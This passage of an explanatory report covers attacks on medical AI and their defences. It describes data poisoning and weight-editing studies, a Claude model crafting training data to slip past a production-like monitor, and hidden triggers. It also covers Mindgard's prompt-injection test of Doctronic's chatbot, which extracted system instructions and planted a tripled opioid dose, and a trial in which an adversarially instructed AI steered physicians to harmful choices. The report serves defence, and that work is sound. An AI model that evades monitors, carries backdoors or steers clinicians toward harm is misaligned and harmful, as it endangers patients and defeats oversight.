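Changing the hidden system instructions, without retraining, did about as much harm. GPT-4o's vaccine recommendations fell from 88.1% to 6.5%, and its recommendations of the unsafe pair rose from 1.0% to 61.2%. A company that resells a model inside its own product could make such a change without its customers seeing it.

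These models had no hidden trigger and gave the bad advice to most patients, so a test that asked about vaccination would have exposed them. General medical benchmarks were much less sensitive. On three of them, the GPT-4o versions trained on poisoned answers scored between 6.5 points lower and 2.7 points higher than their clean counterparts. Yang and colleagues call the performance similar. The largest drops are at least about three times the statistical error, so they are probably real, but a hospital would need the clean version for comparison to notice them.

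The harm grew with the poisoned share of the training set, and for some scans it levelled off only at about 75%. This need not conflict with the finding that a fixed number of poisoned documents is enough, because the training set had a fixed size, so the share and the number rose together. The poisoned examples also had no trigger to separate good answers from bad ones, so every clean example contradicted them.

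The study also tested ways to detect or counter the tampering. In the Llama model, poisoned fine-tuning changed the weights more than clean fine-tuning did, but without a clean version for comparison, nobody can tell whether a model's weights are unusually large. GPT-4 distinguished malicious answers from clean ones less than 1% of the time. After poisoned fine-tuning, rephrasing questions before they reached GPT-4o lowered the average attack success rate by 43 percentage points. When the attacker had included rephrased questions in the training data, the reduction was only 10 points for GPT-4o, and there was none for Llama.

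### False facts written into the weights

An attacker can also edit a trained model directly. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) altered 1.1% of a model's weights to replace a chosen medical fact with a false one, and tested this on 1,025 facts. The edited models became much more likely to give the false answer, even when the researchers reworded the question. The error also spread to related text. For example, a model edited to treat aspirin as a cancer drug mentioned cancer topics more often in general.

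Perplexity on ordinary text stayed the same, so the model seemed as fluent as before. The researchers also built 1,048 false statements from US medical licensing questions and used them to alter Llama-3 8B, which then gave a different answer 36% of the time. On one benchmark, edits of this kind raised the rate at which the same model family complied with forbidden requests from 2% to 58%.

The models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, but hospitals still obtain open models the way it describes. Someone downloads a model from a public repository, adapts it and uploads the new version for others. Anyone in that chain could tamper with the model. Privacy rules give hospitals more reason to use open models, because they can run them without sending patient data elsewhere.

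### Screening the training data

Developers screen training data for harmful content, often with another AI model. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, tested this defence at Anthropic. They told a Claude model to write training data that would pass a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production but still make a small research model misbehave broadly. Claude could practise against the monitor, and it succeeded given enough attempts.

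The researchers deliberately favoured the attacker, and they never deployed the resulting models. The monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. An outsider would rarely get unlimited practice against a company's own monitor, so the experiment doesn't measure how often real poisoned data gets through. It still shows that passing the screen is weak evidence that data is clean if it comes from an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and changes tactics to defeat it.

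A batch of data that looks harmless can also become harmful when a developer mixes it with good data. In *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026), a model instructed to answer only in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, never answered in German after the researchers fine-tuned it on these lists. They then added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users. A model trained on the combined lists answered in German to 72% of prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

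The extra training time did not cause this, because the same number of training steps on the poisoned lists alone still produced no German. The team found a similar effect with a harmful trait. They trained Qwen on examples of cheating on a task's grading, all under one system prompt. With only those examples, 6.7% of its answers under that prompt were misaligned, close to the untrained model's 4.3%. When only a fifth of the data were cheating examples and the rest were clean, the figure rose to 15.7%, but under an ordinary prompt it was 4.5%.

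Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. In the poisoned data, the task (continuing a list) and the trigger (the name) always appear together, so training has no basis for linking the behaviour to one rather than the other, and by default it links it to the task. Clean examples show the task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the explanation. The predicted strength of the backdoor is

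$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

Here $n_p$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and $q$ ranges from 0 for clean data unrelated to the poisoned task to 1 for clean data that matches it. The constants $a$ and $c$ measure how hard it is for training to link the behaviour to the task and to the trigger, respectively. With the paper's illustrative values of $a = 50$ and $c = 1{,}500$, the 5,000 poisoned examples alone give a strength of about 3%. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples raises it to 76%.

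The formula is a hypothesis, and it does not explain why enough poisoned data sometimes works without clean data. The experiments used only two small language models and one image classifier, and no medical records. But they cast doubt on the precaution of checking a supplier's notes by fine-tuning a trial model on them. A hospital could find nothing wrong, then unknowingly create a backdoor by adding its own notes. The supplier's document template might act as the trigger. The researchers suggest removing such identifying features before mixing data, but have not tested this.

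### Why an acceptance test misses a backdoor

Suppose someone has planted a backdoor in the hospital's medication assistant, and its trigger is an unusual combination of words that occurs in one of every 100,000 patient records. Before buying the product, the hospital tries it on 10,000 past records. The chance that at least one of them contains the trigger is

$$1 - \left(1 - \tfrac{1}{100{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 9.5\%$$

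The test therefore has about a 10% chance of including the trigger at all. A 95% chance would take about 300,000 records.

Even if a test of 10,000 drafts includes the trigger, the reviewer may not notice its effect. One bad draft lowers the score by 0.01 percentage points. If the assistant makes ordinary mistakes in 1% of drafts, it is one of about a hundred flawed drafts, and the reviewer has little reason to treat it differently. An attacker can also choose a trigger that never occurs in ordinary records and add it only to the chosen patient's file, so testing on past records would not reveal it, however many were used.

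Retraining can make the problem harder to detect. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers made GPT-4o misbehave by training it on insecure code, then tried to repair it with 10,000 examples of good behaviour. Afterwards, only 0.1% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, but it still gave misaligned answers to two of the eight questions when the system prompt resembled the original coding data.

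Goh and colleagues recommend testing specifically for backdoors, using local cases, and setting multi-step reasoning tasks, which they expect to reveal a poisoned model's faulty logic. These tasks may well expose a false fact that the model relies on everywhere, but they are less likely to expose a backdoor, because the model reasons normally when the trigger is absent.

Testers can look for a backdoor by trying many candidate triggers, and an input similar to the real trigger sometimes activates it. In the cheating experiment, a system prompt that resembled the trigger produced misaligned answers 9.5% of the time. But similar phrases rarely activated the backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted during fine-tuning. A test that finds no backdoor therefore rules out only the triggers that the testers tried.

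A model's internal state can give an earlier warning of misalignment than behavioural tests. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers mixed correct and incorrect training data and tracked an internal feature associated with misaligned behaviour. The feature became active when 5% of the data was incorrect, although the behavioural test found no misaligned answers at that level. A hospital that rents its model over the internet cannot inspect the model's internal state, so only the supplier could run this check.

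### Provenance, signatures and integrity checks

Since testing can miss a planted fault, a hospital also needs evidence about where the model came from and whether anyone has changed it.

**Data provenance** is a record of where the training data came from and who handled it. Goh and colleagues want vendors to document sources, curation and quality filters, much as drug makers must disclose the origin of their ingredients. For a model fine-tuned on patient notes, the record includes the source systems and the period covered. Goh and colleagues assign the check of this record to the hospital's IT security staff, and want a late failure escalated as a possible attack rather than simply rejected. But a documented source can still contain false material. Souly and colleagues note that developers often collect fine-tuning data through outside contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate.

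A **hash** is a short fingerprint that software computes from a whole file, and changing a single model weight produces a different one. A hospital that compares the hash of its copy of an open model with the original developer's hash would detect an edit like those Han and colleagues made. A match shows only that the two files are the same. An attacker who controls the download page could replace both the model and the published hash.

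**Signed model files** address that weakness. The publisher signs the file's hash with a secret key, and customers verify the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that the file hasn't changed since it was signed, but not that the model was clean at that time. A developer who unknowingly trained on poisoned data will sign the poisoned model. Someone who edits an open model can also validly sign the new version under their own name, so the hospital has to decide whose signatures to accept. The signature should also cover the system instructions and configuration files, since Yang and colleagues caused as much harm by changing the instructions as by retraining.

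**A bill of materials** for AI lists a product's models and datasets along with its software components. The FDA requires a software bill of materials for connected devices and has proposed files for foundation models. If researchers find that a public dataset was poisoned, a hospital can search these lists to see which of its products used it. The lists do not show whether any item is safe, so they would not reveal 250 poisoned documents inside a listed dataset. An incomplete list may also look the same as a complete one.

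**Secure boot and secure update** check signatures automatically. With secure boot, a device verifies each piece of software before starting it, beginning with code that an attacker cannot easily change. A secure update system refuses unsigned packages and should also refuse old versions with known flaws. Both can stop an intruder from installing a different model, but they don't help if the supplier's signing process approves a bad one. Secure boot also may not cover a model that the application loads later as an ordinary data file.

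**Runtime integrity checks** repeat the comparison of the model's weights while the product is running, which can catch changes made after startup. An intruder with full control of the computer may be able to falsify the result. The checks cannot detect a backdoor that was in the model from the start, because activating it changes the output but not the weights.

A hospital or other customer that rents a model on the supplier's servers can't use any of the file checks, because it has no file to hash. The supplier may replace the model overnight without changing its name or web interface, and the customer's acceptance test results would then apply only to the old model. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o was no more robust than GPT-4 and that Llama-3.3 70B was more vulnerable than the Llama-2 models, so customers cannot assume that a newer version is safer.

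The hospital should therefore have its own ways to detect silent updates. Its contract can require a fixed model version and advance notice of any replacement, and its software can log the version identifier returned with each answer. To check on the supplier, the hospital can also send the same few hundred test cases every day and compare the answers with earlier ones. Some answers vary by chance, so it needs to measure the normal variation first.

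Replacing the model would probably change the answers to many test cases at once. A false fact about one drug would change none of them unless the test cases included that drug, so they should cover the medicines whose misuse does the most harm. If the answers change, the hospital can stop using the assistant, or return to the earlier version if the supplier still offers it, until the new model has passed the acceptance tests.

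## The Utah prescription-renewal pilot and the Doctronic chatbot

In 2026, a public dispute arose in Utah over which version of a product a security test covers. An AI system had started renewing prescriptions there, and a security firm had fooled a chatbot made by the same company.

### What Utah allowed

Normally only licensed clinicians may authorise a prescription. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the legislature created in 2024, can temporarily waive such rules for a company while the state monitors how the company's product performs. In October 2025 the office signed a 12-month agreement with Doctronic, a New York start-up that runs a telehealth clinic and a free medical chatbot. The Utah Department of Commerce announced the pilot on 6 January 2026 in *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals*.

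The Utah Department of Commerce's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out the steps for renewing a prescription. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose from the photo and checks them against Surescripts, a network that carries prescriptions between US clinics and pharmacies. The AI then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent changes in health. If the answers fit the guidelines, it approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days; otherwise, it passes the case to a physician.

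The system may renew only the drugs on an attached list of about 190, which includes blood-pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners. The list leaves out controlled substances, which the law restricts because people misuse them. The AI may not start or change a treatment.

Physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every renewal after it reaches the pharmacy, and from then on they check 5–10% of renewals each month. *As Utah gives AI the power to prescribe some drugs* (Nolan, 2026) reported a stricter rule of 250 reviewed renewals for each category of medication. Doctronic employs the reviewing physicians.

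The agreement's cybersecurity clause requires Doctronic to guard against data leaks, keep its test environments separate from the live system and check the integrity of its software. The clause does not mention attacks through the model's inputs, but Doctronic promises in its proposal that a second language model will review every conversation.

### What Mindgard obtained from the public chatbot

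On 9 January the security firm Mindgard used prompt injection to test the chatbot on Doctronic's public website. It apparently acted on its own initiative, since its timeline lists no contact with Doctronic until two weeks later. Mindgard reported the results in *Doctronic is Now Accepting New Patients (and Unsafe Instructions)*.

The testers extracted about 60 pages of system instructions. The chatbot accepted a false claim that authorities had suspended COVID-19 vaccines, and it recommended methamphetamine for social withdrawal. It also adopted 30 mg of the opioid OxyContin every 12 hours as the standard starting dose, three times the usual amount.

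When a user asks for a video visit, the chatbot writes a clinical note for the physician to read beforehand. In Mindgard's test, this note recommended the false, tripled dose for an invented patient without showing that the figure came from the user. According to Mindgard, the product also stored the note and fed it into the user's later chats. The product's medical record therefore contained text from an untrusted user, which later steps treated as reliable.

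Mindgard's test involved no prescription requests or real consultations, so it does not show whether a physician would have accepted the note. Mindgard points out that US doctors cannot prescribe OxyContin without seeing the patient in person. Its article shows successful sessions but gives no attack success rate. Aaron Portnoy, the firm's chief product officer, said in Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* that such targets were among the easiest he had broken.

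Mindgard sells tools and services for testing AI systems, so it profits when companies worry about attacks like this one. That is a reason for caution about how it presented the findings, but not about the outputs, which Doctronic did not dispute. Mindgard blurred an important distinction by introducing Doctronic as the AI that refills prescriptions in Utah, and Axios's headline was about a bot that prescribes. The chatbot Mindgard tested was separate from the Utah refill service, and a physician has to authorise any prescription that begins with the chatbot.

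### The replies from Doctronic and the state

Doctronic mainly responded that Mindgard had tested the wrong system. Matt Pavelle, its co-chief executive, gave the fullest account in MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*. He called the Utah system "structurally different". It reads medications from the patient's records and can renew only what a clinician has already prescribed. It checks doses and drug interactions against outside clinical databases and refers cases with unusual behaviour to a physician. Another AI layer, which the company calls its guardian, monitors conversations for risky behaviour.

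Pavelle also argued that Mindgard had only made a chatbot produce unsafe text in a single session, a known property of language models. The text did not authorise a prescription or change anything for other users. He told Axios that Doctronic excludes controlled substances such as OxyContin from all its programmes, whatever appears in a conversation or a note.

Utah's AI office took the same view. It told MedCity News that it valued independent red teaming and had required physician review, escalation and regular reports because it knew of such risks before the pilot began. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* acknowledged the vulnerabilities and said that "hard stops" prevented unauthorised dispensing of controlled drugs. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident.

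Pavelle's point about the single session does not fully answer Mindgard's report that the stored note carried the false dose into later chats. The state concluded that the safeguards greatly reduced the risk "to typical users", but that assurance does not cover deliberate attacks.

### Whether the tested build is the deployed build

Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told MedCity News that his firm could neither prove nor disprove that a separate version existed. Outsiders can hardly test the pilot system, because they would need a verified identity, a Utah address and an existing prescription, and any renewal they obtained could end up at a real pharmacy. These barriers also deter attackers.

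The differences Pavelle listed are nearly all in the software around the model. He did not say that the pilot uses a different foundation model or one that resists planted text. If the pilot and the public chatbot share a model and much of their instructions, the pilot's interview can probably be manipulated too, and its safety depends on the surrounding checks. Mindgard's test provides little evidence about those checks because the public chatbot did not have them.

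A direct test would settle more than the exchange of statements did. The agreement already requires a test environment separate from the live system, where Doctronic could load a copy of the pilot with fictitious patients and a dummy pharmacy and invite outside testers who know which defences are in place. The test report would have to record everything that affects the result: the model version, system instructions, filters, connected databases and drug list. Testers would need to repeat the attacks after significant changes, since Doctronic's proposal includes regular updates to its guidelines and safety settings. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Stanford health policy scholar Michelle Mello has warned of the same problem in the pilot's contract, fearing that vendors may significantly change an accepted tool without facing the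 scrutiny it first received.

Doctronic's accuracy figures cannot replace such a test. The company says its AI's treatment plans matched those of clinicians 99.2% of the time, but that figure comes from 500 urgent-care consultations rather than prescription renewals, and nobody in that study was trying to deceive the system.

The public chatbot remains a concern regardless of the pilot's merits. Doctronic serves tens of thousands of people a day, according to its proposal. The agreement excludes the company's other services, so the state's oversight of the pilot does not cover them. The reply that Mindgard had tested only the public chatbot does not address the risk to these users.

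### A fixed drug list when the model is fooled

Pavelle told MedCity News that a researcher might persuade the chatbot to say it would prescribe a drug outside the list, but that the chatbot could not change the code that decides whether to prescribe it. If that is right, this deterministic check would block OxyContin even if the model were completely subverted.

This depends on how Doctronic built the check. Like the pregnancy check that would stop the thalidomide advice, it has to test the finished order against the record, not the conversation. The model must also not have permission to edit the list. If all of this holds, the worst a manipulated model can do in one renewal is send out 90 days of a listed drug at a dose a clinician once prescribed.

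Renewing a drug on the list can still hurt a patient. Pavelle doubted that there was "a large black market for statins", but black markets are only one of the dangers. The list includes the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide. A patient whose kidneys have begun to fail may need a lower dose of a blood thinner or a different drug, and the system has to learn about the kidney problem from the interview or the records. The Surescripts search should reveal a newer prescription with a different dose, but if a doctor stopped a drug, there may be no new prescription to find.

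Patients who want a renewal can lie about their symptoms, as they can to a doctor, so prompt injection gives them little extra power. Someone who wants to harm another patient would first have to get into that person's verified account or alter the records the system uses. An ordinary mistake in the interview is a more likely danger than manipulation.

A list is also practical because a regulator can tighten it without retraining the model, as Utah has already done. *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the state prepared for its medical licensing board, mentions the removal of one drug. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reports that two had been removed by November.

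### Reporting a flaw in an AI product

Mindgard says it followed coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells the maker privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. On 23 January it asked Doctronic through a support form, and then by email, how to report a vulnerability. Someone at the company replied the same day, received a PDF of the findings and said they had passed it to an internal team. Two days later an automated message closed the ticket. Mindgard wrote on 27 January that the problem remained and that it intended to publish. An automated message closed the ticket again on 29 January. Mindgard published on 3 March, 39 days after its first message.

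Doctronic told Axios that it welcomes responsible disclosure and does its own adversarial testing. The security report evidently reached the company, but the support system handled it like a customer complaint. Makers of medical AI need a published address for security reports, read by people who can reproduce an attack. Only those people should be able to close a case, and only after testing the fix.

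They should also tell the finder which products are affected. If Doctronic had explained in January how the pilot differed from the public chatbot, and perhaps offered a supervised test, the two sides might have resolved their disagreement privately instead of arguing in the press.

Attackers can reword a blocked attack, so the retest has to include new variations. Because the same attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next, a useful report also gives the number of attempts and successes, along with the product version and the date.

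The regulator of a safety-critical product should also hear about the flaw. Utah's agreement requires Doctronic to report user complaints and any patient harm it learns of, but a researcher's warning about harm that has not happened fits neither category well. Mindgard's timeline lists messages only to Doctronic, although the firm says it shared its findings with "the relevant parties".

### The medical board's objection and the pilot in late 2026

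On 20 April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board signed a letter urging the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They complained that nobody had consulted them before it started. Their main objection concerned clinical care rather than security. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* reports that they feared patients could stay on outdated treatment for months without contact with a physician.

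The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot was already safe because a physician approved every renewal. It reminded the board of its advisory role and invited it to review the data.

In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a physician. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the other 9%, or about 6.5% of all requests. Under the final phase of the agreement, most renewals like these would go to the pharmacy without a physician seeing them. The state judged the disagreements mostly mild and reported in its slides that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. These figures come from ordinary patients, so they do not measure resistance to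 attack.

The FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in the dispute, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026) argued that the FDA should set the rules, because a state office with a mandate to encourage innovation is poorly placed to judge safety.

Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026) reported that a physician still had to approve every Doctronic renewal in October 2026. Doctronic had expected tens of thousands of patients in the first year, but the pilot was still in a phase meant to cover the first 250. Either few patients had used it, the state was counting 250 for each category of drug, or the state had chosen to wait. The 12-month agreement ran until 24 October and allows one extension of up to a year. HealthDay wrote on 4 November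 that Utah had kept the programme, but did not mention an extension.

Utah has meanwhile approved more pilots, with some changes. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) describes agreements with two large health systems and a role for outside evaluators. Nolla Health's app began prescribing acne creams and gels in October and may prescribe only eight products. Nolla met the licensing board before the launch, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the prescription reviews. August AI plans to renew prescriptions for chronic conditions and needs written approval before reducing human oversight.

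## Can clinicians notice a subverted assistant? A trial with 225 physicians

Utah's pilot relies on physicians to catch the AI's mistakes, and the products that draft radiology reports leave the final word to a radiologist. It is tempting to count this human review as a defence against attackers too. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A clinician reviews every output before it affects a patient.
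2. A competent clinician notices bad advice.
3. So a subverted model cannot do much harm.

The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes clinicians as the last line of defence against algorithmic mistakes, whether a national regulator or the hospital oversees the software. This assumes that clinicians check the software's output and that they notice its mistakes. The first assumption often fails in practice. Under Utah's agreement, for instance, physicians would eventually check only a small share of renewals. Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Rx* (2025) adds that hospitals expect doctors to rely on AI to reduce errors and also to know when to overrule it, which the business professor Christopher Myers calls "an immense, almost superhuman, burden". The second assumption is harder to judge, because most studies of bad AI advice use errors that the AI doesn't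 defend. A trial published in October 2026 tested it with a model that was trying to mislead physicians.

### Design and results

In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), 225 physicians from 42 countries consulted a conversational AI while making diagnostic and treatment decisions on anonymised cases. All the cases came from neurocritical care (the intensive care of patients with severe brain injury or disease). The physicians came from eight clinical disciplines, but all had expertise in that field.

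Each physician used the same model under two sets of instructions, without knowing that the instructions differed. The aligned version steered them towards the correct option and the adversarial version towards a harmful one, as determined by expert consensus.

| | Aligned AI | Adversarial AI |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful decisions | 2% | 49% |
| Correct decisions | 83% | 25% |
| Other decisions (by subtraction) | 15% | 26% |
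| Physicians who made at least one harmful decision | 21 of 225 | 190 of 225 |

The percentages cover 2,485 decision points. The adjusted difference in harmful decisions was 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval, 43 to 51). More experienced physicians had no clear advantage.

Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision with the adversarial AI, 141 reported nothing unusual about it. The other 49 reported something odd. Only two physicians said they suspected systematic steering or manipulation.

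Some physicians or some cases were more resistant than others. Each physician made about 11 decisions, perhaps five or six of them with each version of the AI. If every decision with the adversarial AI had carried the same 49% risk of a harmful choice, only about six of the 225 physicians would have avoided harmful choices altogether, but 35 did. Experience alone evidently does not explain this. If the way these physicians worked does, hospitals could learn from it.

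The 47-point difference overstates how much the adversarial AI worsened the physicians' own judgement. Both versions of the AI steered them, so the 2% and 83% show how they decided with good advice, and nobody knows how they would have decided alone. Unaided physicians would probably have made more than 2% harmful decisions, but it is hard to believe that specialists working in their own field would have chosen a harmful option half the time.

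### How far the result carries over

Hudes, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, notes that the physicians worked on written cases. On a ward, a doctor could examine the patient again, and a nurse or pharmacist might question the order. But a ward doctor is also busier and may give each draft less thought than a volunteer in a trial. The field may matter too, because neurocritical care involves many decisions about unconscious patients with uncertain prospects, and a harmful option might stand out more in a field with clearer rules. Yesil (2026), in *Adversarial AI easily manipulates expert physician decisions*, points out that the steering was deliberate, so the trial does not show how often ordinary products mislead doctors.

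The attacker in the trial also had unusual power, because the adversarial instructions set the model's purpose for the whole conversation. To get that much control over a real product, an attacker would have to change its system instructions, as Yang and colleagues did in their experiments, or replace the model through the update channel.

A single instruction hidden in a referral letter is less useful to an attacker than a model with a hostile purpose. The assistant may ignore the instruction, and even if it complies, the effect can fade. In Lee and colleagues' simulated chats, the harmful advice was less common by the last turn. A physician who asks a follow-up question may therefore get a better answer, whereas a model with a hostile purpose can respond with another argument for the harmful choice.

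The trial gives a rough value for the last factor in the earlier formula for harm, the chance that something goes wrong once the model follows the attacker. Suppose again that a planted letter fools the medication assistant half the time. If physicians then go along with the bad draft 49% of the time, their review cuts the targeted patient's risk from one in two to about one in four. They would probably catch more than half of bad drafts if the model made just one wrong suggestion and did not argue for it. Omissions may be an exception, since physicians rarely noticed them in the study by Hauke and colleagues, and a model that leaves out a diagnosis doesn't need to persuade anyone.

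### Automation bias

Physicians can also follow wrong advice that comes without persuasion. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount contradictory information. Researchers first described this bias in aviation.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course on using AI critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult advice from GPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three of the cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given error-free advice. Its preferred diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the other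 group. The effect was smaller than in the neurocritical care trial, but the advice was sound for half the cases, and only about 70% of the participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an older study of mammograms that found a much larger effect. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists suggested ratings that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct readings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced. A product with a backdoor could build trust in the same way before its trigger appears.

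*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) cites an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made physicians less accurate whichever label it carried, so the word "automation" may be misleading. Having a colleague pass on the assistant's recommendation would therefore not solve the problem.

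### Studies in which physicians held up

Some recent experiments found physicians much harder to mislead. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia's biomedical informatics department, reports on a study of nearly 800 people who diagnosed skin conditions with an AI that explained its reasoning. Primary care physicians were as accurate as before even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing explanation. Medical students followed the bad advice more often. But when the AI's answer came first, even the physicians deferred to it more.

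*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found automation bias in its purest form in about 7% of cases. The pathologists were reluctant to accept suggestions, right or wrong, that contradicted their first assessment. Time pressure did not make the errors more frequent, though it seemed to make them worse.

Distrust of AI can also be a problem. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public, and both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice. If a hospital trained its staff to suspect every recommendation, they might reject more good advice than bad.

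*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial in working clinics, looked for signs that physicians copied a chatbot's assessments into their notes. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of physicians whose patients had used the chatbot from those of other physicians. This suggests they copied little, but the chatbot was not set up to mislead anyone, so the trial could not show whether the physicians would have noticed an attack.

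These results are compatible with the neurocritical care trial. The pathologists had already formed a view before they saw the suggestion, and the physicians in the skin study did worse when they hadn't formed one first. The wrong advice in both studies was also fixed, whereas a model in conversation can adapt its argument to the doctor's objections. No study has yet given the same physicians both kinds of test, so we can only guess how much each explanation matters.

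### Forms of review that survive a subverted model

Human review can still work as a security control if the reviewer has independent access to the source data, such as the laboratory results, medication list and original letter. A doctor who checks a draft order against the assistant's summary of the record will miss whatever the summary leaves out. *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI* warns that assistants built into the record system make independent review harder, because they present recommendations to clinicians who have not worked through the case themselves.

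Checking the assistant's output also has to be easy. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify. It adds that explanations do not reliably help and can increase trust in wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. For the medication assistant, ordinary code could fetch the latest kidney test from the laboratory system and show it beside the proposed dose, so the doctor does not have to search for it or trust the model's account of it.

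Source data is not enough by itself. The radiologists in the mammogram study had the images in front of them and still followed the wrong suggestions. Source data also doesn't help if it is false, as with a forged scan.

A second measure is to have the clinician record a decision before seeing the AI's advice, as the skin study suggests. This may lead to worse decisions when the AI has not been subverted. Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared the two orders in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 that they had customised for collaboration. Overall scores did not differ significantly, at 85% when the AI went first and 82% when the physician did. Both were above the 75% that physicians achieved with conventional resources. But the group that saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9% better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

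The physician's recorded decision should stay hidden from the model. In the same trial, the AI's output contained all three of the physician's initial diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases when it had seen them, and in 3% when it had not, so part of its apparent agreement was repetition. *Clinician input steers frontier AI models toward both accurate and harmful decisions* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) examined the same influence across 21 variants of eight newer models. A subverted model could also use the physician's first opinion to argue against it more effectively.

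A doctor who writes down an answer can still change it later, but the hospital can compare the written answer with the final order. Everett and colleagues found that after physicians had seen the AI's view, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 of about 147 cases and fell in 12. Investigating every change would therefore mean querying more than four in ten cases, most of them improvements. It makes more sense to act only on changes that introduce a high-risk treatment.

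For those orders, such as blood thinners, opioids or chemotherapy, a second person can check independently. A pharmacist who receives the patient's record and the proposed drug, without first seeing the assistant's reasoning, can reach a separate judgement. If the pharmacist consults the same assistant, the argument that persuaded the doctor may also persuade the pharmacist. Even if the two were misled independently, at the trial's rate of 49% each, about 24% of the harmful orders would get through.

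Software can supply another opinion. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians consulted ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice contained planted errors in three of six cases. Half of them also saw the model's general benchmark accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation. The researchers calculated these ratings from the judgements of three models from other families. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half. No one attacked the rating models, but planted text might fool them, as it can fool a supervisor model.

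Clinicians who fail to stop an attack can also help a hospital discover it. About a quarter of the physicians who made harmful decisions with the adversarial AI noticed something unusual. One report of something unusual is weak evidence, but a hospital that collects these reports could see a pattern if the attack affects many patients. An attack on a single patient would produce at most one or two reports.

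### Patients on their own

Patients who use a product alone have fewer defences than clinicians. In the skin study, lay people's accuracy fell by about 21% when the AI gave a wrong answer with an explanation, while physicians' accuracy held steady. In an MIT Media Lab experiment reported by Digital Health Insights, people who were not told the source of medical answers preferred the AI's answers to physicians' answers, even when the AI's were inaccurate.

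Patients also struggle to use sound models. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026) gave 1,298 people medical scenarios to assess. The models identified the relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when working alone, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than the control group. A patient may leave out an important symptom or misread the reply, so a product can be unsafe even if its model is safe.

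The measures that protect clinicians mostly assume resources that a patient at home rarely has, such as the full record and enough knowledge to form a useful first opinion. A pharmacist still reviews a prescription before the patient gets the drug, but nobody reviews an assistant's advice before a patient stops taking a tablet, injects more insulin or ignores chest pain. Products that patients use alone therefore have to rely on deterministic checks and on rules that pass dangerous cases to a human.

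## Threat modelling of a medical device, and who should do it

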